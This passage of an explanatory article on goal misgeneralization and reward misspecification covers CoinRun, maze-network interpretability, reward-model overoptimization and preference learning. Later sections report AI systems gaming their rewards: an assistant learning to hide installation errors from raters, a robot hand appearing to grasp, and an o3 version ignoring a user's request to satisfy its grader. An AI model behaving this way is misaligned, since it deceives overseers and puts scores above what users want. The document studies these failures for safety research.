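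Human evolution shows that a powerful selection process can produce capable agents that don't pursue the quantity it selected for, but it is poor evidence of how often this will happen in AI. Pope points out that humans evolved only once. In 2022, Pope gave evolution about 4% of the weight of evidence on how training objectives relate to learned values, compared with about 60% for human learning within a lifetime. Pope called the estimate "not very deeply considered" and later shifted a lot of weight to results from machine learning.

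Human evolution is also weak evidence that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. Evolution had no designers whose intentions could make the reward correct, and the rewards that train human brains never closely matched fitness. CoinRun is much better evidence because its reward was correct, and researchers could change the training levels and see the goal change.

Another important difference is that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favor those who acted on it. A language model learns many human concepts from text before developers start to reward its behavior, so they can reward it for acting on a concept it already has. Soares's warning still applies, because a system can understand a concept without pursuing it. But people who learn about inclusive fitness today usually get no reward for pursuing it, so their indifference is weak evidence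 about what an AI would do after being rewarded for acting on a concept it understands.

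## How can a test show which explanation is right?

An AI system's behavior after a distribution shift rarely shows why the system went wrong. The robots in versions B and C, for example, make identical mistakes for different reasons. To find the cause, developers often need to retrain the system, change its reward or examine its network. Four tests help to separate the explanations.

| Test | Misspecified reward | Goal misgeneralization | Unrepresentable goal |
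|---|---|---|---|
| Score the unwanted behavior with the original reward | High score | Low score | Low score |
| Add distinguishing situations to training | The unwanted behavior continues | The system learns the intended goal | The score stays below the maximum |
| Briefly tune the system on the intended task | Success or failure | Usually success | Failure |
| Look inside the network for the feature the goal depends on | Present or absent | Present or absent | Absent |

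### Scoring and retraining

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on two Atari games that illustrate the scoring test. In one of them, Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, according to the game's documentation. But punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Because the unwanted behavior scores high, the test suggests that the reward is misspecified.

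In Pong, an agent has to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. The game makes that paddle follow the ball, so the vertical positions of the paddle and ball are correlated above 0.99, and the agents learned to rely on the paddle. When researchers made the opponent invisible but let it play as usual, the agents scored about as badly as random players. The reward still counted only points won and lost, so a flawed reward does not explain the low scores.

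A low score leaves several explanations open, including a capability failure. If an agent has learned to follow the opponent's paddle, making that paddle invisible leaves it nothing to follow, so its bad play could just as well come from a lost skill. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This is a better test of the proxy goal, because an agent that tracks the paddle should line up with the wrong place.

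Adding training situations where the intended goal and its proxy call for different actions can show whether a failure is goal misgeneralization or an unrepresentable goal. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels made agents much less likely to miss it, whereas the greyscale robot never gets more than half the reward when the balls are placed at random. If the system learns the intended goal, the reward, inputs and architecture were good enough. Failure is harder to interpret, because the new situations may have been too rare. That explanation is less plausible with minimax regret training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to concentrate on levels where the agent does badly.

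However, retraining tests what a type of network can learn. It does not show what the network that failed had already learned.

### Brief tuning

Tuning starts from the failed network. Shah and colleagues call a system capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with learning from scratch. Researchers who study image classifiers can check this with little compute. They freeze the earlier layers, which compute features, and retrain only the last layer, which combines those features into an answer.

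*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) applied this to image classifiers that relied on the background instead of the object. The networks had also learned to recognize the objects, in some cases without any training examples in which object and background disagreed. Retraining the last layer on a small set of pictures whose backgrounds were unrelated to the objects made the classifiers rely mainly on the objects. For large models, this took minutes on a single graphics processor. The last layer can only reweight what earlier layers provide, so the original mistake must have been in the weighting. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also attributes the improvement to the network relying less on the part that computes the misleading feature.

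If the retrained layer still fails, the intended goal may be unrepresentable, or the network may have learned the right features badly. *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that ordinary training causes the second problem when the right features predict the training labels less reliably than the misleading ones do. The features can then end up worse than those the network started with. If this is why the layer fails, the inputs and architecture are adequate, but the network needs longer training in more than its last layer.

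The tuning data also have to vary, or even the greyscale robot could pass the test by learning to go right.

### Inside the maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed search for a goal inside a misgeneralizing agent. The paper studies one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-maze networks, trained with the cheese placed at random within a 5-by-5 region at the top right. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

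They first studied the mouse's behavior in 5,239 mazes with the cheese outside that region. In each maze, the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner at a "decision square". It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, and in many others it went to the corner. A statistical model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, using only three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the cheese to the decision square in a straight line, and from the cheese to the decision square along the path. Even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line. They concluded that the network pursues different goals in different contexts.

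Next they looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an image. About halfway through the network there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16. The researchers plotted the channels and found 11 whose high values tracked the cheese's position in the maze.

A network may compute something without using it, so the researchers also replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's moves mainly through the position of the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

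The researchers could even steer the mouse by changing a single number. They set one activation in one of the channels to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. To measure their control, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead straight to the target:

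(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either, so the network probably also tracks cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

The researchers also used a method that did not require choosing channels. They recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference, the "cheese vector", from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to move towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Using both vectors at once produced both effects, which suggests that the network handles the two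 destinations at least partly separately.

These results count strongly against the claim that the intended goal was unrepresentable. The image showed the cheese, the network located it, and the location influenced the mouse's moves. When the mouse went to the corner anyway, the network had information about the cheese but gave it too little weight in that context. The same search would find nothing that distinguishes the two tables in the greyscale robot, because both would produce identical activations.

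The study does not show that the network has a concept of cheese as something to obtain, because a channel that responded to any patch of the right color could pass the same tests. The cheese moved around within a small region during training, so tracking it was useful. If the cheese had always been in the same corner, the network might never have developed channels that track it.

### The CoinRun actor and critic

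As with the mouse, which had two destinations, it is hard to name a single goal that the CoinRun agent learned. The agent has two parts that learn together, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. In training, the critic's estimates guide the changes to the actor. Langosco and colleagues checked whether both parts had learned the same proxy.

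They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. To test the actor, they built levels with an end wall that it could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of this wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it went through the wall and continued right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

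So the actor's moves fit "go right", the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and neither fits "get the coin". Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would wrongly predict that it stops at the wall, so predicting behavior requires studying the actor. The critic matters more for what the actor will learn next, and Langosco and colleagues warn that a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic's estimates were correct.

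Whether the critic's estimates amount to a goal is debatable. They are predictions of reward, and throughout training the reward came at the wall. The estimates did not depend on the coin, but this made them no less accurate, because every training level ended with one.

### Searching for goals in language models

Researchers have since tried to read goals from the activations of larger models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a text grid. They then trained probes, small classifiers that used the model's activations to predict what each square contained. The better probe classified roughly 70% of squares correctly, and its top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two squares off.

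They used these decoded maps to separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief. If a move is bad on the real grid but the best one on the decoded map, the model may have been pursuing the right goal with a wrong belief about where things were. On average, 57.9% of the bad moves fit this description, ranging from 37.4% to 88.4% depending on grid size and the number of walls. Such moves look more like capability failures than pursuit of another goal. But the model had only four possible moves, so some of its mistakes would match the decoded map by chance. The real grid also explained its moves better overall than the decoded map did.

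Other mistakes looked more like the pursuit of a competing goal. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

It is less clear than in the maze network that the model uses what the probes find, because editing the activations changed its moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once. The probes also needed labeled examples of the goal square, so they could locate a goal the researchers already knew about but could not discover an unexpected one. The probes in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) had the same limitation. In that paper, a network learned to predict the behavior of agents without labels for their subgoals.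 Linear probes could identify the current subgoal about 50% of the time from the middle of the network onwards, up from 30% in earlier layers. But these subgoals belonged to the agents whose behavior the network predicted, and a network can represent such subgoals without pursuing them.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to the whole approach. Its experiment trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier failed. The paper attributes this to the fact that many different sets of weights can produce the same goal, so there is no common pattern in the weights to find, but it notes that the type of classifier could also be responsible. The result is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a universal goal detector, but it is a weaker objection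 to the maze study, which examined activations in a single network and changed them to check their effects.

### Remedies as evidence

A successful remedy is evidence about the cause of a failure if it would not have worked under the other explanations. Several remedies for goal misgeneralization meet this condition, but not all do.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used feedback from a language model in the cheese maze. They trained an agent for 50 million steps, then showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of its runs. In 80% of the queries, the model's response noted that the runs didn't distinguish the cheese from its location. Following its suggestion to place the cheese at random, the researchers recorded 158 runs in such mazes and had the model compare them in 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 tended to choose the second run, so they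 asked about each pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it to train the agent for another 25 million steps, but only in the original mazes.

This remedy works only if the agent can see the cheese and the original training left the goal underspecified. The researchers tried ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear in training. With seven of them, the agent did better in fully random mazes than one that had kept the original reward, and with the other three it did about equally well. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese never moved. One would expect no gain at size 1 if the failure was goal misgeneralization, because the new reward could not favor the cheese over the corner in those mazes, as with color and position in version B.

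Letting an agent ask an expert for help is a less informative test, because an expert can make up for almost any deficiency. A greyscale robot that asked for help on half its tables, chosen at random, would lift the red ball on half of the tables where it now lifts the blue one. When the agent asks is more revealing. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent hand over control to an expert that had trained with randomly placed coins. Asking when it was unsure which move to make helped the agent collect more coins, but asking at random moments helped more. When the agent asked because it was unsure, it was mostly at the right-hand wall and had already passed the coin.

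The researchers then trained two systems to decide when to ask for help, this time on the test levels. One received the game's image and asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% of the time without one, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

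The evidence is indirect because it doesn't include an attempt to decode the coin's position, which earlier layers might still contain. But it makes a useful contrast with the maze network. Agents trained with randomly placed coins do learn to seek them, so the coin was representable. This agent apparently never learned to represent it because the reward never depended on distinguishing the coin from the end of the level. The absence of a feature from a trained network is therefore not enough to show that the goal was unrepresentable.

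Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had a *CoinRun* agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without giving it any reward. A proprietary algorithm compared the agent's observations there with the training levels and produced two reward functions that both fit the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical image for each and pick the correct one, which takes a single bit of feedback. The agent trained on the chosen reward for another 100,000 steps.

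| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximizes the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Maximizes the candidate that a person chose | 71.70% |

This remedy works only if the intended reward is among the candidates. If the training reward had been wrong, both candidates would have fit the wrong reward. If the agent had been unable to see coins, neither candidate could have depended on them. The gain is therefore good evidence of underspecification. Some of the gain could come from the 100,000 steps of extra practice in the new levels, which the standard agent did not get, but that is very little compared with the 200 million steps of the original training.

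### Policies that people can read

People can read an agent's policy directly if it takes the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem in Pong this way. Their tree compared the agent's own paddle with the opponent's and made little use of the ball. A more common tool, a map of which parts of the image matter to a network, had not revealed the problem because it highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect for an agent that plays properly.

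The researchers chose a different fix for each diagnosis. For Pong, they kept the same reward but removed the opponent from the agent's inputs and retrained it. The retrained agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. For Kangaroo, they added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the agent then completed the level.

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) turned such trees into short programs and corrected them by hand. In the Pong program, they replaced the opponent's position with the ball's. The program then played as well as before and no longer did badly when the opponent stood still. In Seaquest, players are supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards killing enemies and gives nothing for each diver saved. Adding one line that sends the submarine up once it has collected a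 diver raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.

Editing the program works whether the reward was wrong, as in Seaquest, or right, as in Pong, so it cannot distinguish between those two cases. But it works only if the intended policy can be written in terms of the program's inputs, so a successful edit rules out an unrepresentable goal. Editing could not fix the greyscale robot, because its program would have no variable for color.

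Reading an agent's policy can also show that what looks like a wrong goal is something else. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents a case study in detecting goal misgeneralization, in which an agent has to get past lava to a goal that is always in the top right corner in training. The agent's policy was a decision tree, which showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, which is closer to a capability failure than to competent pursuit of another goal. Retraining with random layouts fixed the problem. This shows that the tree could represent a better policy, but not whether the original failure was one of capability or of goals.

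The paper also warns that a tree copied from a trained neural network often performs much worse than the network, so reading the tree may be misleading. Both Delfosse et al. and Kohler et al. made their trees this way. In Pong, at least, the original networks failed the same test when the opponent disappeared.

Developers who switch to a readable policy to find a wrong goal could make the intended goal unrepresentable. The trees for Atari games, for example, work from a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen. Kohler and colleagues point out that if this list leaves out the oxygen bar in Seaquest, the agent cannot learn to act on it.

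## Where does the line fall when the reward is learned from people?

Developers can't write a reward formula for a good story or a tactful reply, so they train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to score the behavior of a second network, the policy. Because both networks learn, one failure can fit two categories. If the reward model learns the wrong lesson from correct judgments and the policy exploits the mistake, the reward model has misgeneralized and the policy is gaming a misspecified reward.

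### From comparisons to a policy

First, people see pairs of responses and choose the better one in each. The reward model gives every response a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. When A scores one point higher, they choose it 73% of the time, and when it scores three points higher, they choose it 95% of the time.

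In the second stage, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. People usually don't judge these new responses.

Suppose the true value of an answer depends only on its length. It rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words, then falls by one point for each further 100. The raters judge accurately, but they only compare answers between 100 and 300 words long. Their choices are predicted perfectly both by the true rule and by a simpler rule that gives one point per 100 words at any length. Suppose training happens to produce a reward model that follows the simpler rule.

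| Length of answer | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 2 | 2 |
| 300 words | 3 | 3 |
| 400 words | 4 | 2 |
| 600 words | 6 | 0 |
| 1,000 words | 10 | −4 |

A policy that starts with 200-word answers improves until it reaches 300 words. After that, its score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

The reward model's mistake comes from underspecification, though the term *goal* misgeneralization fits only loosely because a reward model only predicts choices. The policy's 1,000-word answer scores 10 and the ideal answer scores 3, so the scoring test points to a misspecified reward. Both diagnoses are right. New comparisons between 300-word and 600-word answers would correct the reward model, but more training against the old one would only make the answers longer.

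### Accurate judgments, wrong reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in three simulated robot tasks. They generated the preferences from a known reward, so the judgments were accurate, and they trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
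|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. A spoon behind the patient's head has a negative difference, so it scored better than one at the mouth. The resulting policy scored 277 on the learned reward but −27 on the true reward, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 124 and 129, respectively. Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in optimizing the learned reward, and the fault was in the reward model.

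High held-out accuracy did not reliably indicate good behavior. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behavior than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. The policies had begun to behave in ways that the held-out comparisons did not cover.

A reward model can also be unable to represent what people want. In a separate feeding experiment, the researchers removed information about the food from the inputs. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time. But when the reward model lacked the information too, success fell to 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had it. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food, because the reward model could not detect spills and so could not penalize them. The goal was unrepresentable in the reward model, so the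 policy's reward was misspecified.

The itch-scratching task is harder to classify. The reward model had all the necessary information, but neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully. The original network may have been able to represent the concept of a successful scratch without ever learning it.

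Researchers use different names for such failures. Tien and colleagues distinguish the failure they study from goal misgeneralization, in which the true reward is available throughout training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects the same kind of confusion to goal misgeneralization, noting that it can make agents pursue incorrect goals. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term reward hacking when a policy exploits a reward model's preference for length or flattery, but their fix is meant to improve how the reward model generalizes. They split its internal representation in two, let only one part determine the score, and train the other to hold incidental features such as length.

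### More optimization, worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy optimizes a learned reward. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. The labels always agreed with the gold scores, so they were correct by construction.

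The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the term in parentheses is α − β log d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

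Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers with one more point of proxy score then raises the gold score by half a point on average, so the noise slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failure on answers unlike its training data, and they too give the example of a reward model that always favors longer answers.

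That is a diagnosis of misgeneralization, although they also describe the phenomenon as a special case of specification gaming. The experiment does not rule out a gap in the hypothesis class, because the smallest proxies had 2,000 times fewer parameters than the gold model and may have been unable to reproduce its scores. Larger proxies held up better under optimization, as one would expect if size was part of the problem.

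Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality. If such a policy learns from correct comparisons that longer answers are always better, it has no separate reward to game, so the natural diagnosis is goal misgeneralization. The diagnosis for the same mistake can therefore depend on whether training uses a separate reward model.

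More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Their theory also implies that developers should let the policy's divergence from the original policy grow only with log M. They tested this by selecting or reweighting sampled answers and did not train a policy.

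Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the same pattern with human preferences. They trained one policy on a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' choices between counseling replies, and another on a reward model fitted to readers' choices between stories. The reward models' scores kept rising, but scores on separate benchmarks peaked at 3.69 for counseling and 58.9 for writing, then fell to 3.37 and 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

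The researchers then retrained the reward model with about 15,000 additional comparisons that targeted the bad habits in counseling. The new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly in different ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that refreshing a reward model reduces the problem only when the updates are done in particular ways. Baldo and colleagues got better results by having another language model look for new habits during training and write penalties for them, which raised the final benchmark scores to 3.80 and 60.5.

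These failures are harder to diagnose than those in the gold-model experiments, because nobody knows whether the human choices were all correct. Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless and becomes a problem only when most replies do it, but people who compare single replies cannot express that objection. Part of the problem may therefore be what the developers asked people to compare. But the policy also exploited the reward model when training covered several turns and the reward model could see earlier replies, so the comparison format was not the only problem.

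### The laptop and the molding clay

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) separates two failures in reward learning, using robots that learn a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In its example of reward misspecification, a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop to show that liquids should stay away from anything water could damage, but the robot learns to avoid laptops. In its example of out-of-distribution misgeneralization, the robot learns a reward that is right for the objects it trained on, such as a paintbrush that belongs in a bag of art supplies, but gives an arbitrary value to molding clay.

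In both examples the demonstrations were correct but the learned reward extended them badly, so both are generalization failures of the reward learner. Both also leave the policy with a misspecified reward, but they need different remedies. "Avoid laptops" is a definite rule, and a demonstration in which someone carries a dry book past the laptop would be evidence against it. The value for clay is more like the label that the terrain classifier gave to lava, and the remedy is to give the robot some way to relate clay to familiar objects.

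GIFT uses a language model to compare the demonstrations with other trajectories and describe the person's intent, for example "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, such as clay, the model checks whether it serves the same purpose as a training object, such as a paintbrush. If so, the robot scores the new object as if it were the training object, without retraining. In Amin and colleagues' simulations with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT predicted which of two trajectories a person would prefer more accurately than methods that matched objects by appearance or name. Those methods can confuse a paintbrush with a toothbrush. GIFT improved on the next best method by about 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones.

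The underspecification remains, however. Packing a paintbrush also fits the intent "set aside painting supplies", which would exclude the clay. The language model has to choose between these descriptions, and the system does not yet ask the person when it is uncertain.

### The shoplifting answer

InstructGPT is an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues first suggested that this was goal misgeneralization. They speculated that training had included few harmful questions, so the goal of always giving an informative answer had earned as much reward as the intended goal of giving one only when the question was harmless.

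Shah and colleagues also noted that the labelers might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, because their instructions during the model's training put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In that case the feedback favored the behavior, and the failure was not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the rewards on such questions were quite noisy, with some labelers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues did not decide whether the failure was goal misgeneralization.

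Noise in the labels makes the diagnosis depend on small majorities. If a fraction f of labelers chose the advice over a refusal, a reward model that fits their choices scores the advice log(f / (1 − f)) higher than the refusal. That difference is 0.41 points if 60% chose the advice, and the refusal leads by the same amount if only 40% did. If half chose it, the two responses score the same, and the policy's behavior depends on its earlier training and inductive biases.

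This case comes from a real training run, unlike the hypothetical pull-request case, so records from the run could settle how to classify it. The useful records would be the comparisons on harmful questions, the reward model's scores for the advice and for a refusal, and the questions used to train the policy.

| What the records show | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Most labelers chose harmful advice over refusals | Misspecified reward, caused by the labels or the instructions |
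| Labelers chose refusals or saw few such questions, but the reward model scores the advice higher | The reward model misgeneralized, so the policy's reward was misspecified |
| The reward model scores the refusal higher, but the policy rarely met such questions in training | Goal misgeneralization by the policy |
| The reward model scores the refusal higher, and the policy often met such questions | Training failed to find a higher-scoring policy |

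The reward model's scores are the easiest of these to check, because checking them takes only the saved network and two answers. A higher score for the advice would rule out the last two rows. The comparisons would then show whether the error came from the labelers or from how the reward model generalized. The demonstrations used to train the policy before reinforcement learning would also help, because the policy might have learned to answer such questions from them.

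### Raters who cannot see everything

Records of what labelers chose do not show whether they saw enough to judge well. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this source of error, and mention a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the problem mathematically. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. If the log does not mention the program, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

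In a simplified version, suppose installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 7 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and skipping the installation 0. If the log doesn't mention the program, the rater considers a hidden failure and a skipped installation equally likely, so they value the log at −3.

| Assistant's behavior | True average value | Average value to the rater |
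|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 |

A reward model that fits the rater's choices therefore trains the assistant to hide errors. A rater would prefer the assistant to show errors only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better because it makes raters overestimate its results more. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to keep raters from underestimating its results. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no trace, an assistant with a distrustful rater may produce a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, and the policies that look best differ from those that are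 best, a policy that looks best must do at least one of the two.

The result holds even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that reproduces the raters' judgments exactly and a policy that earns the highest possible score. Neither network has misgeneralized. The assistant also has full information about the errors, so it could represent the intended goal. The reward is misspecified because the raters could not observe something they cared about. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists under goal misspecification an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators, but no better at giving correct answers.

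One remedy is to model what the raters see and believe, and to interpret their choices accordingly. In three of four test settings, this produced the best policy where the standard method did not. But it cannot always recover the missing information. In the installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the raters' choices depend only on the average reward across the two cases. If they consider the cases equally likely, a reward of 7 for both fits their choices as well as 0 for success with errors shown and 14 for success with errors suppressed. The second reward would teach the assistant to suppress errors, and no number of comparisons based on the same logs could rule it out. Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgments based on partial information, which are easy to collect, with some that are harder to collect, in which the raters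 see everything.

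## When language models exploit their graders, which failure is it?

Language models learn from text what exams, software tests and graders are, so a model can learn to aim for the score itself. "Get a high score" is a proxy goal that fits any training reward, correct or not. A model that learns this goal under a correct reward has misgeneralized. But if it is later scored by a weak grader, it will exploit the weakness, and anyone who sees only that behavior will take it for specification gaming.

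### Two scores for one program

A grader is anything that scores a model's work, such as a reward model, a person or a set of software tests. Suppose a model earns one point in training whenever its program passes the tests, and the tests are so thorough that only correct programs pass. After training, a user asks for a program that doubles numbers, but a typo in one of the user's tests gives the double of 3 as 7. The model notices the typo and writes a program that returns 7 for 3 and doubles every other number.

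| Program | Score for being correct | Score for passing the user's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every number | 1 | 0 |
| Doubles every number except 3 | 0 | 1 |

As in the pull-request case, the unwanted behavior's score depends on how we describe the original reward. A reward for correct programs gives the special case a low score, which points to goal misgeneralization. A reward for passing whatever tests come with the problem gives it a high score, which points to a misspecified reward.

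If the original reward is defined as "whatever the grader awards", a model that aims at the score will score high wherever it predicts its grader correctly. The test would then never diagnose goal misgeneralization, even in a model that learned to aim at the score from perfectly accurate grading.

A second model might have trained on tests full of typing errors and learned to write special cases because they earned points. It would give the user the same program. Correcting the user's test would fix the immediate problem with either model, but only the second model's training reward needs correcting.

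### A proxy goal that correct rewards never penalize

Adding training situations that distinguish the learned goal from the intended one can correct a robot that always lifts the left ball, but not a model that aims at a high score, because a correct grader gives high scores only for doing what the designers want.

Let ε be the share of training situations in which the grader rewards the wrong thing, and c the average number of points that the intended policy f\* loses there by doing the right thing. If f is a policy that always does what the grader rewards, then

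s(f) − s(f\*) = εc

The two policies score equally when graders are accurate (ε = 0), and f scores higher when graders make any errors. The only distinguishing situations are those with grading errors, so adding more of them favors the proxy goal. Minimax regret training doesn't help, because f always achieves the best possible score.

The formula assumes that f predicts its grader perfectly. A real model will sometimes predict wrongly and lose reward, but this may only train it to predict the grader better.

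*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about varied training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A policy can collect a lot of reward without representing a grader, as the boat in CoastRunners presumably did. Reward-seeking can also depend on context. For example, a model might think about graders when it writes code, which resembles its training, but not in ordinary conversation.

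Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that training favors about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. If training does favor them about equally, the reward underspecifies the goal a second time, because developers who knew that a model cared about doing well in training still would not know exactly what it cared about.

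The third explanation, that the model can't represent the intended goal, fits at least some cases poorly. Højmark and colleagues present a transcript in which a user asks for an odd number, while a block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, explicitly disregards the request in order to satisfy the grader. The model plainly understood what the user wanted, but the researchers picked this example by hand, so the transcript is weak evidence of how often this happens. In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction for more serious cases. They call harm "misalignment" if a system knowingly acts against its developers' intent, and a "mistake" if it did not know that its actions would be harmful.

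### Acceptable answers, more hacking

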